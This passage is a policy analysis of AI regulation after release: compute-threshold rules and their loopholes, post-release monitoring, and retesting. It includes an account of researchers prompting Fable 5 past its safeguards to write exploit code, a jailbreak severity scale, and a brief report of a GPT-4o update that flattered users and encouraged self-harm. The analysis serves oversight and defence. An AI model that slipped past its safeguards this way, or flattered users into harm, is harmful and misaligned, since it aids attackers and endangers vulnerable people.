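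Withholding a model also prevents beneficial uses. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can run open-weight models on their own computers to look for flaws and respond to attacks, and that some safety research requires direct access to the weights. The harm from releasing a model, by contrast, may depend on steps the assessment did not cover, such as obtaining laboratory materials.

The case for caution is that a developer can end a delay at any time but can never recall published weights. How much this matters depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of delay loses 1 unit of benefit and that releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous loses 200. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the expected loss from immediate release is 20 units. Waiting six months loses 6, so it is worthwhile if the wait would reveal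 the danger. If the chance is below 3 percent, the expected loss from immediate release is less than 6, so releasing the model now is better.

The calculation also shows that waiting is pointless if nobody tests new techniques on the model during those six months, because the developer gives up 6 units of benefit and learns nothing. A developer who delays a release should therefore keep trying to enhance the model, or let outsiders try under controlled access.

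Tse and colleagues would allow full publication only if the risk is acceptable for both the model itself and the modified versions people are likely to make. In less certain cases, they suggest controlled downloads for approved users, or hosting the model while the evaluation continues. They would also be less strict when examining models well below the leading ones, so that a worst-case rule doesn't delay every small release.

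This is a reasonable compromise if "worst case" means the strongest attacker on a stated list, with a stated budget. Developers should also publish the yearly factor and the period they assumed. Critics could then argue that the factor should have been 3 instead of 2, and later experiments on the released model could show which figure was closer.

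## Laws that count changes made after release

Developers can use a safety margin to allow for later changes to a model, but a law also has to settle who is responsible for those changes. Suppose a manufacturer gets a van approved for the road and a workshop turns it into an ambulance. The law could treat the ambulance as the same van, still covered by the manufacturer's approval and the manufacturer's responsibility. It could treat the ambulance as a new vehicle that the workshop has to get approved from scratch. Or it could hold the manufacturer responsible for the van and the workshop only for the conversion.

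AI laws use all three approaches, and they mostly choose between them by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate for a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Further training adds to this total in the same way. Developers budget these operations before training, so they can tell early whether a model will exceed a legal limit, whereas its capabilities only become clear later.

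### The US control on model weights

The American control of January 2025, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, about 30 times as many as V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 because companies worldwide already stored weaker models, so a lower limit would have achieved little. Goodman and Wolcott had used the same reasoning for computers, setting the floor for controls at the level already widely available.

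The count included all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting data. The law thus treated a modified model as the same product with a higher count. A company with a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could have sent the weights abroad without a license. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would have raised the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the company would then have needed one. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology, and further training on other chips did not exempt them.

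Open-weight models were exempt, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. At the time, the bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the moment.

The bureau also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because a foreign military has no reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one. To apply this clause, officials would have estimated how many operations it takes to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If the estimate had been 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed no license, although it was above the basic limit.

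This clause would have accounted for some post-release enhancement automatically. If someone improved an open-weight model and published the result, the improved version could become the new point of comparison, which would raise the limit for closed models. But the clause compared models by their training operations, not their test scores, so a closed model that performed unusually well for its training could have been exempt while being more capable than any open model.

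### Closed models built from open ones

A company can also download open weights, train them further and keep the result private. Summaries of the rule differ on how much training it allowed before such a model became controlled. Some give 10 percent and others 25. The Federal Register text contains both numbers, but the 10 percent belongs to a separate provision on training data.

Under the entry, a model built from published weights stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but only the entry has legal force. The entry also has two notes numbered 2. One defines training operations and the other describes the exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one, so it is unclear what the 25 percent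 refers to. This ambiguity would rarely have mattered, because the fixed figure would have applied unless the 25 percent was of a number larger than 10^26.

Suppose a company added 2 × 10^25 operations of training to an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25. The total would have been above 10^26, but the company would not have needed a license, because the added training was below 2.5 × 10^25. If it had added 3 × 10^25, it would have needed a license unless it published the new weights. It would also have needed one if it had added 2 × 10^25 to its own closed model trained with 9 × 10^25.

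The different treatment makes sense if a foreign buyer could repeat the additional training on the same open weights, but less sense if the company used data that nobody else has. The bureau counted the computation used in a modification but did not account for how hard the modification would be to copy.

The 10 percent provision concerned distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add its training operations as well. For example, a student model might have used 2 × 10^25 training operations, a fifth of them on unpublished data from a teacher model with unpublished weights. If the teacher had used 9 × 10^25 training operations, the student's total would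 have counted as at least 1.1 × 10^26.

Few of the distillation experiments of 2025 would have come near the 10 percent threshold. The *s1* run added only a tiny fraction to the computation already used to train its base model, and its training examples were public, so they would have been exempt anyway. The provision was better suited to a laboratory that trains a new model largely on the outputs of a secret model.

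Exporters never had to comply with these requirements. They had until May 15, 2025, to prepare, and the bureau announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau formally removed entry 4E091 in November 2026, in the same rule that limits remote access to chips. There is therefore no record of how exporters would have counted their operations or how officials would have checked them.

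### One third of the original training

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the *provider* of a model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, and its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, only a third of the threshold for the presumption, although it scored close to the leading American models of its time.

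The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on changes to AI models. Anything the original provider does to a model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's life, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then their duties cover only the modification.

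The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the limit as deliberately high, so that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The table applies the limit to an original model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is 2 × 10^24.

| Modification | Operations added | Share of the original | Total | New provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, smaller change | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
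| One company, larger change | 3 × 10^24 | 50% | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Three companies in succession | 1.8 × 10^24 each | 30% each | 1.14 × 10^25 | None of the three |

The three companies together nearly double the training compute and take the total past 10^25, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. Yet none of them becomes a provider, while the single company that stops at 9 × 10^24 does. Comparing each company's share with the model it received would not help, because the second company would then have added 23 percent and the third 19 percent.

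A law could add up successive modifications instead. The second company would then bring the total added to 60 percent of the original and become the provider, partly because of someone else's work. It would also have to find out how much computation the first company used, which many publishers of modified models never report. This approach would be fairer if each modifier had to publish the amount of its own computation along with the weights.

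Modifiers may not know the original figure either. Freshfields explains that if they cannot estimate it, they use a third of 10^25 as the threshold for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Oddly, this means a company that knows the model in the table took 6 × 10^24 operations can add 2 × 10^24 before it becomes a provider, while a company that doesn't know can add only about 3.3 × 10^22, a sixtieth as much.

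Cursor says it used about three times as much computation to develop Composer 2 as had gone into the open-weight base model. That is about nine times the one-third limit. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the European Union, it should count as the provider of a new model.

DeepSeek's mathematics run raised V3's contest score about fivefold with less than 4 percent of the chip-hours of the original training, which put it well below the one-third threshold. Someone outside DeepSeek who did the same with the published weights would have had none of a provider's duties. The one-third rule identifies companies that come close to training a new model, but it is a poor guide to how much a change adds to what a model can do.

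### California and New York

California came close to the European approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result was a "derivative", and the original developer had to guard against its risks too. Copies of a covered model combined with other software were also derivatives, so the bill was one of the few texts to deal with scaffolding. But Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that if the original model was below 10^26 operations, no amount of fine-tuning brought the result under the bill.

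Senate Bill 53, which California enacted in September 2025, closes part of that gap. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The largest developers have to explain how they decide that a modification is substantial.

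The law is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model. But the law places its duties on a *frontier developer*, a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the limit. On the most natural reading, neither company meets that definition, so nobody has to publish anything about the finished model. The same reading exempts a company that makes a modest change to a model already above 10^26. This spares small modifiers from reporting, but the original developer's report may then describe a model quite different from the one people are using.

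The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would have covered a large company that distilled its own model but not a newcomer that distilled somebody else's. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

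A federal law that copied California's definitions would leave the same gap when one company trains a model and another finishes it. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring a modifier to count the computation already used to train the model, but they would then need to set a minimum for the computation the modifier adds. Otherwise, anyone who fine-tuned a large open-weight model, even briefly, would count as a frontier developer.

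### Four ways to gain ability without the operations

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer get a more capable model while staying below a compute limit. They tested the techniques against the AI Act, Senate Bill 1047 and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

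With fine-tuning, the difficulty is to decide how much should count. The AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation, including the fine-tuning a provider does before release. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that counting every small run would be impractical, and proposed counting fine-tuning only above 15 percent of the original training. They derived the figure from a well-known study of how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. Chance differences between training runs changed the error by about 1 percent, so an improvement of 2 percent was probably real. Since error falls roughly with the 0.15th power of computation, achieving that takes

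0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much training, or 14.4 percent more.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue for 15 percent partly on practical grounds. For a model at the American limit, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations can afford. But the number is a weak measure of new ability, because it describes more general-purpose training, whereas a recipient usually fine-tunes for a particular purpose. DeepSeek's mathematics run and Toolformer's fine-tuning both stayed far below 15 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved models with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computation.

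They estimate that distillation lets a student model match its teacher with up to about ten times less computation. A company could train a teacher above the limit, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the limit. They suggest either placing duties on every student whose teacher is above the limit or dividing the limit by ten for distilled models. The tenfold figure overstates the saving for a student that outperforms its teacher. With one related technique they reviewed, computation fell by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only matched the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it did better.

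*Model expansion* means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Published savings in training range from 20 to 76 percent. In one experiment, the small starting model took 1 percent of the computation, and the expanded model needed about half the usual training.

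Expansion can make a compute limit ineffective in two ways. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and expands it with another 5 × 10^25, each run is below the American limit of 10^26, but the total is above it. A law that counts operations cumulatively, like the AI Act, probably catches this. But if the expanded model took 6 × 10^25 operations in total and performs like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, even a cumulative count leaves it below the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the American limit for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest compute savings.

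A regulator who followed all this advice would set one limit for ordinary models, another for distilled ones and a third for expanded ones. Each limit would rest on an estimate of how much computation a technique saves, which changes whenever someone improves the technique, and many developers use several techniques on the same model. The adjustments would make a count of operations reflect ability more closely, but the count would lose its main advantage, which is that developers can work it out in advance and agree on the result.

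### Inference and scaffolding

Inference compute is even harder to include in the count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal computation can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They propose counting the equivalent training compute toward the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 1,000 times the usual computation would count as 10^24 × 100 = 10^26 operations.

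A model has no fixed inference compute. The same weights could be below the limit when one customer wants a quick answer and above it when another runs the model all night. A law could use the cap that the developer of a hosted model sets, but an open-weight model has no such cap. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that supervision would be difficult for mathematics and programming, since regulators would have to watch hundreds of models with much less training. They also expect the cost of using so much inference compute to limit the problem, though AISI's long hacking runs cost only about $10 on average.

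Scaffolding usually adds no training operations. A programmer can give a model a browser, a command line and a notes file in an afternoon, and the change won't count toward any limit on training compute.

The table compares how the two most detailed counting rules treat each kind of enhancement.

| Enhancement | US entry 4E091 (withdrawn) | EU AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counted, with an allowance for models built from open weights | Counted for the original provider; makes others providers above one third |
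| Distillation | Teacher's training counted in some cases | Writing the training data counts; teacher's own training apparently does not |
| Model expansion | Counted as further training | Probably counted as further training |
| Inference compute | Not counted | Not counted |
| Scaffolding and tools | Not counted | Not counted |

A count of training compute can still serve as a first filter. A regulator can use it to identify, with little effort, the few companies able to build the most capable models, and can then ask for tests of what those models do. The count cannot show when a released model has become dangerous, because the enhancements that need the least compute add little to it, and some add nothing.

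### Who should have the duties?

Lawmakers who give up on measuring modifications precisely must still decide whom to hold responsible for them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three options. It defines a *downstream developer* as anyone who modifies another company's model, including by adding scaffolding.

Lawmakers could place duties on modifiers, such as testing the changed model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. They could instead require the original developer to add safeguards and restrict what customers can change. Or they could pass no new rules, explain how existing law on compensation for harm applies to modifiers, and publish voluntary guidance.

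The case for placing duties directly on those who modify a model starts with the fact that the original developer cannot predict every modification. If the developer's safeguards fail, a regulator with power only over the developer cannot act against the company that caused the problem. Modifiers can also raise the danger by accident. A company that trains a model to find security flaws in its own products has also trained it to find them in other people's. If only the original developer has duties, even careful rules lose much of their effect once somebody else has changed the model.

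Regulating the people who modify models is hard because they are numerous, varied and often small. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website at the end of 2024. At $142,000 per model, the price worked out from AISI's task set, thorough hacking tests for all of them would have cost about $11 billion. Most such versions do something harmless, such as answering in another language, so nearly all of that money would have done nothing for safety. Small modifiers may also lack the information about the original model that they would need to test it properly. And a criminal who strips a model's safeguards at home will not file a report, even if the law requires one.

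Placing the duties on the original developer avoids most of these problems. It works fairly well for hosted models, because the developer controls the training service and can refuse a customer. But a developer liable for everything customers do may forbid useful changes along with dangerous ones. With open weights, the developer can realistically act only before release, by leaving out dangerous knowledge or holding the model back.

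Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance now and requiring that rules for original developers cover the risks of modification. They would impose direct duties only on modifiers who can still raise the danger to an unacceptable level.

That order is sensible, but who falls into the last group matters more. The one-third rule would cover Cursor, whose model writes software for paying customers, and miss someone who spends $20 training an open-weight model on papers about pathogens. A better rule would depend on how close the original model was to a danger threshold, and whether the modifier trained it in the field that threshold covers or removed its safeguards. Someone who fine-tuned a strong model on virology would then have to test it before publishing the weights, while someone who adapted a weak model to translate recipes would have no duties.

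Such a test requires judgment, so modifiers could not apply it as mechanically as a count of operations. The original developer would also have to publish the model's score in each dangerous field, so that modifiers know how close to a threshold they are starting. The duty should apply when a modified model is published, because publishing passes the new ability on to people with less skill. Regulators can also find modifiers most easily when they publish under their own names.

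## Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal after release

A duty to test a modified model does little good if nobody knows it was modified. American export officials had the same problem with computers, which buyers could move, resell or upgrade after delivery. They relied on security plans signed by the buyers, reports from exporters, and visits to the machines.

### Checks on computers after shipment

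A buyer in a country such as China or India usually had to sign a *security safeguard plan* to get a powerful computer under license. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security paid particular attention to people who would use the computer remotely. Someone at each remote site might also have to sign the plan if users there could run any program they chose, but one signature was enough if the users worked for a large company and could run only business software.

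According to GAO, exporters had to record the date of each shipment, the intended use, and the names and addresses of the buyer and every intermediary. Later they also had to report each licensed computer or upgrade above 0.75 weighted teraflops by the end of the following month. Officials could learn from these reports where a machine had gone, but not whether the buyer had since resold it or added processors from a local dealer.

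In 1997 it emerged that several computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer without a license. That November, Congress required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to about 50 countries, including those that hadn't needed a license. Officials recorded the serial number and, if they could tell, whether someone had upgraded the machine. They asked who had remote access, looked for signs of a military owner, and considered whether security seemed too strict for an ordinary business. GAO reported the first year's results.

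| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favorable. In another case, still open, its staff found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

China first agreed to inspection visits in June 1998. Of the computers in China that nobody visited, 105 had been shipped before then, and 82 lacked a certificate that the agreement required. The agreement left every visit to the Chinese government's discretion. A Chinese ministry would carry out the inspection, American officials could attend only by invitation, and China allowed no visit more than six months after a computer arrived.

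Even a completed visit showed little more than where the computer was. Energy Department officials told GAO that a user can easily conceal what a computer is doing. Inspectors could have examined the data inside, but that would have been expensive and intrusive and required experts. The government mostly left exporters to check whether buyers followed their security plans.

The number of machines was growing too. GAO found that by August 1999 the United States had approved 4,092 such computers for export to these countries since the law took effect. Commerce warned that it would soon be impossible to visit them all, but it had no analysis showing when that would happen.

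In later years, officials checked only a sample of all controlled goods. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce completed checks on 428 of the 7,680 licenses it had approved for countries of concern, or about 6 percent. Nearly all of these licenses had conditions, but only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of theirs. More than a third of the companies it asked said American officials had not raised the conditions with them.

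The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, the bureau selected 642 of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, or about one in 14,600. Many of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the ratio makes the coverage look worse than it was. But 23 of the selected checks never took place, and staff left another 76 open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on a watch list. The bureau's software could not send reminders, and managers learned of the missed checks from the auditors.

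### What the host of a model can see and change

The company that hosts a model has much better information than those inspectors did, and it can act without visiting anyone.

| Question | Exported computer | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Officials have to visit | On the host's own computers |
| Who uses it? | Officials rely on the buyer's word and what visitors notice | The host has account details, which may be false |
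| What do they use it for? | Users can easily conceal this | The host can read requests and answers |
| Has the user improved it? | Visitors may notice added processors | The host sees any training on its own service, but only part of the customer's scaffolding |
| Can the maker change or withdraw it? | Hardly ever | Yes, within hours |

A host can look for misuse only in the records it keeps. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company acknowledged that this requirement hurt it with customers.

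Hundreds of millions of people send requests, far too many for staff to read, so hosts rely on *classifiers*, which are filters made from smaller AI systems. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers are meant to block all requests for things like ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. For now, they also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. They block many lower-risk requests as a precaution. They are supposed to allow ordinary debugging.

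A log records what a user asked for but not why. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Anthropic therefore also considers whether other widely available models could find the same flaws, and counts the request as lower risk if they could. Which requests count as lower risk changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the host has to keep adjusting its classifiers even if its own model stays the same.

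The host can also retest a model when someone publishes a new scaffold, and then limit the length of runs, restrict access or return to an older version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

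On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's account of what happened next.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix what was wrong with it. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

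At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Many of them found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

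The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old safeguards did. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

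On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with officials.

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The order cited national security but gave no details, and the company said on June 12 that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions after reviewing national security concerns.

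Officials had some reason to act quickly. Three days after the release, they could hardly be sure whether a method that exposed minor flaws would also expose serious ones. Because the model was hosted, they could stop its use while they found out.

But the order was badly suited to the problem. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order also denied attackers nothing they couldn't get from models still on sale, at least for the demonstrated flaws. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in getting its product back.

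Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and told companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

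The order was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). They argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from it not to depend on American AI, because they can lose access overnight. As evidence, they cite the Chinese company Z.AI, which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day with a promise of borderless access, and a Japanese laboratory that advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls.

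Building a model takes longer than a day, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and the advertising. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because a business that fears losing a hosted model can download an open-weight one, which no government can switch off. Frequent withdrawals could therefore move users from hosted models, where monitoring is possible, to ones that nobody can monitor.

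### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

In June 2026, companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a *jailbreak* was, meaning a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

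| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? |
| Breadth | On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Staff can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

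Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The same output would score zero today, because the flaw is public and every security scanner detects it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, so it would also belong at CJS-0.

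This comparison is a sensible way to decide what needs urgent attention, and other testers can repeat it. But the result depends on which tasks they try. A jailbreak demonstrated on an easy flaw may also work on hard ones, so assessors should try it on the hardest tasks the model can do before scoring it zero.

Scoring a jailbreak by comparison with existing tools can also leave every company without a reason to fix the problem. If two companies' models leak the same dangerous ability, each company can point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero. A fixed upper limit on what any model may reveal would prevent this.

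The four criteria would also work for enhancements unrelated to jailbreaks. A new fine-tuning recipe might add a lot of capability in many fields but require a skilled team and data that few people have, while a free scaffold might add less but work for anyone who downloads it. Scoring both would help a developer decide which to test first.

All this depends on somebody reporting the discovery. Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises this openness but notes that the channel pays nothing and covers only hacking, not areas such as biological weapons. Most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs entirely.

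### After the weights are public

None of these measures reaches a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it could not withdraw downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

The best time to act is therefore before the last stage of release. GLM-5.3 had a *staged release*, which began with access for approved testers and ended with the release of the weights. In a release like this, the developer can watch for unexpected uses at each stage and still change its plans. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the main technical tools for open-weight models, along with filtering of training data and tamper resistance.

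Staged release works only if the early users do what later recipients will do. Customers who use a model over a network can try new scaffolds but cannot train it freely, so this stage reveals little about fine-tuning. Some approved testers therefore need the weights themselves. The developer also has to be willing to stop the release, and the earlier stages serve mainly as advertising if it has already announced a publication date.

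After a model is published, researchers can try to trace its *derived models*, the versions that other people make from it. Tse and colleagues describe several methods. An investigator can compare two models to infer whether one descends from the other. The developer can put a hidden mark in the weights that survives some kinds of modification. Researchers have also proposed a searchable map of public models and their relationships, which would help an investigator find all the known descendants of a dangerous model.

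People can defeat these methods with some effort, so tracing works best on those who are not hiding. Cursor's users needed no special technique to recognize Kimi K2.5, because the company had left in place a label that a criminal would have removed. Tracing does not restore control over a copy, but Tse and colleagues think it is still worthwhile because it makes anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators establish afterward where a model came from.

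Someone also has to look for derived models that are more capable than the original. The operators of model-hosting websites are in the best position to do this, since they can see which versions are popular and can require users to identify themselves. Testing every version thoroughly would cost far too much, but operators could run a short, cheap test on each popular version and run the full test only on those that score unusually high.

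Websites can also remove a dangerous version of a model, which makes it harder to find but does not stop people from using existing copies. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on the original model's use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

Developers can learn indirectly about misuse of open-weight models by monitoring hosted ones. If criminals start using a hosted model to write a new kind of fraudulent message, they are probably doing the same with open-weight models of similar ability. Tse and colleagues also recommend shared systems for early warnings and incident reports. They say such methods can reveal types of misuse but do not show developers everything people do with a downloaded model. They consider monitoring of open-weight models underdeveloped and note that developers acknowledge the gap.

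The other option is to make an attack less likely to succeed. If testers find that a cheap change to a public model makes it much better at hacking, they can tell software companies which flaws the modified model finds before describing the change publicly. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence for dangerous genes, whichever model the customer used.

Tse and colleagues build this preparation into their thresholds. They would allow more capable open-weight releases in a society better able to withstand the harm, provided its defenses improve faster than attackers do. But people everywhere can download the weights. A developer may consider only well-defended targets, and an attacker may then use the model against a hospital in a country with poor computer security. Developers should therefore base the threshold on the worst-prepared places an attacker could reach.

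### When to test again

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer makes an important change to the training data, the training method, the model's design, its tools or the form of release. This leaves out most of the changes recipients make, so a useful list of *retest triggers* also has to include events that outsiders can observe.

| Trigger | Who could act | Hosted model | Open weights |
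|---|---|---|---|
| A new scaffold | The developer, or a government testing institute | Retest, then add filters or limit runs | Retest, warn defenders, delay the next release |
| A cheap fine-tuning method | The developer, or whoever runs a training service | Test customers' models, or restrict training in dangerous fields | Try the method on the public weights and warn defenders |
| A stronger derived model | The modifier, or the website that hosts it | Withdraw it if it runs on the host's service | Remove the download, trace related versions |
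| A new jailbreak | The developer, after a report from outside | Add a classifier or suspend access | Little, because users can already remove the safeguards |
| Elapsed time | The developer, with an outside body checking | Retest and adjust the safeguards | Retest and use the result for the next release |

Developers constantly publish new scaffolds, so fully retesting a model with each one would be wasteful. A tester could first try the scaffold on a few dozen tasks and continue only if the score rises by more than chance would explain. The same approach would work for a fine-tuning method, but someone would have to train the model first. A training run like the one in *s1* is cheap enough that cost doesn't justify skipping it.

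A trigger based on single improvements can miss several small ones. Take the earlier example of a model with a time horizon of 4 hours and a threshold of 10. The developer promises to retest if anyone publishes a technique that improves a similar model by a factor of 2. Two techniques then appear, each with a factor of 1.6. Neither sets off a retest, but if their effects multiply, the model reaches

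4 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 10.24 hours

The developer could avoid this by keeping a running total of the improvements since the last test and retesting when the total reaches a factor of 2. Enhancements often overlap, so this would sometimes cause an unnecessary retest, but that is much less serious than missing the threshold.

A stronger derived model is harder to deal with, because the people who know about it may not be able to assess it. The hosting website has the download figures, the modifier knows what they changed, and the original developer has the tests. Websites could notify the developer when a derived model becomes popular or its publisher claims a large gain in a dangerous field. If the developer no longer exists or does not respond, a government institute such as AISI would have to test the model.

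Changes in how customers use a hosted model can matter as much as new techniques. BIS now imposes a duty when a data center starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies. Similarly, a host could retest a model when it sees in its logs that customers have begun running the model for days instead of minutes.

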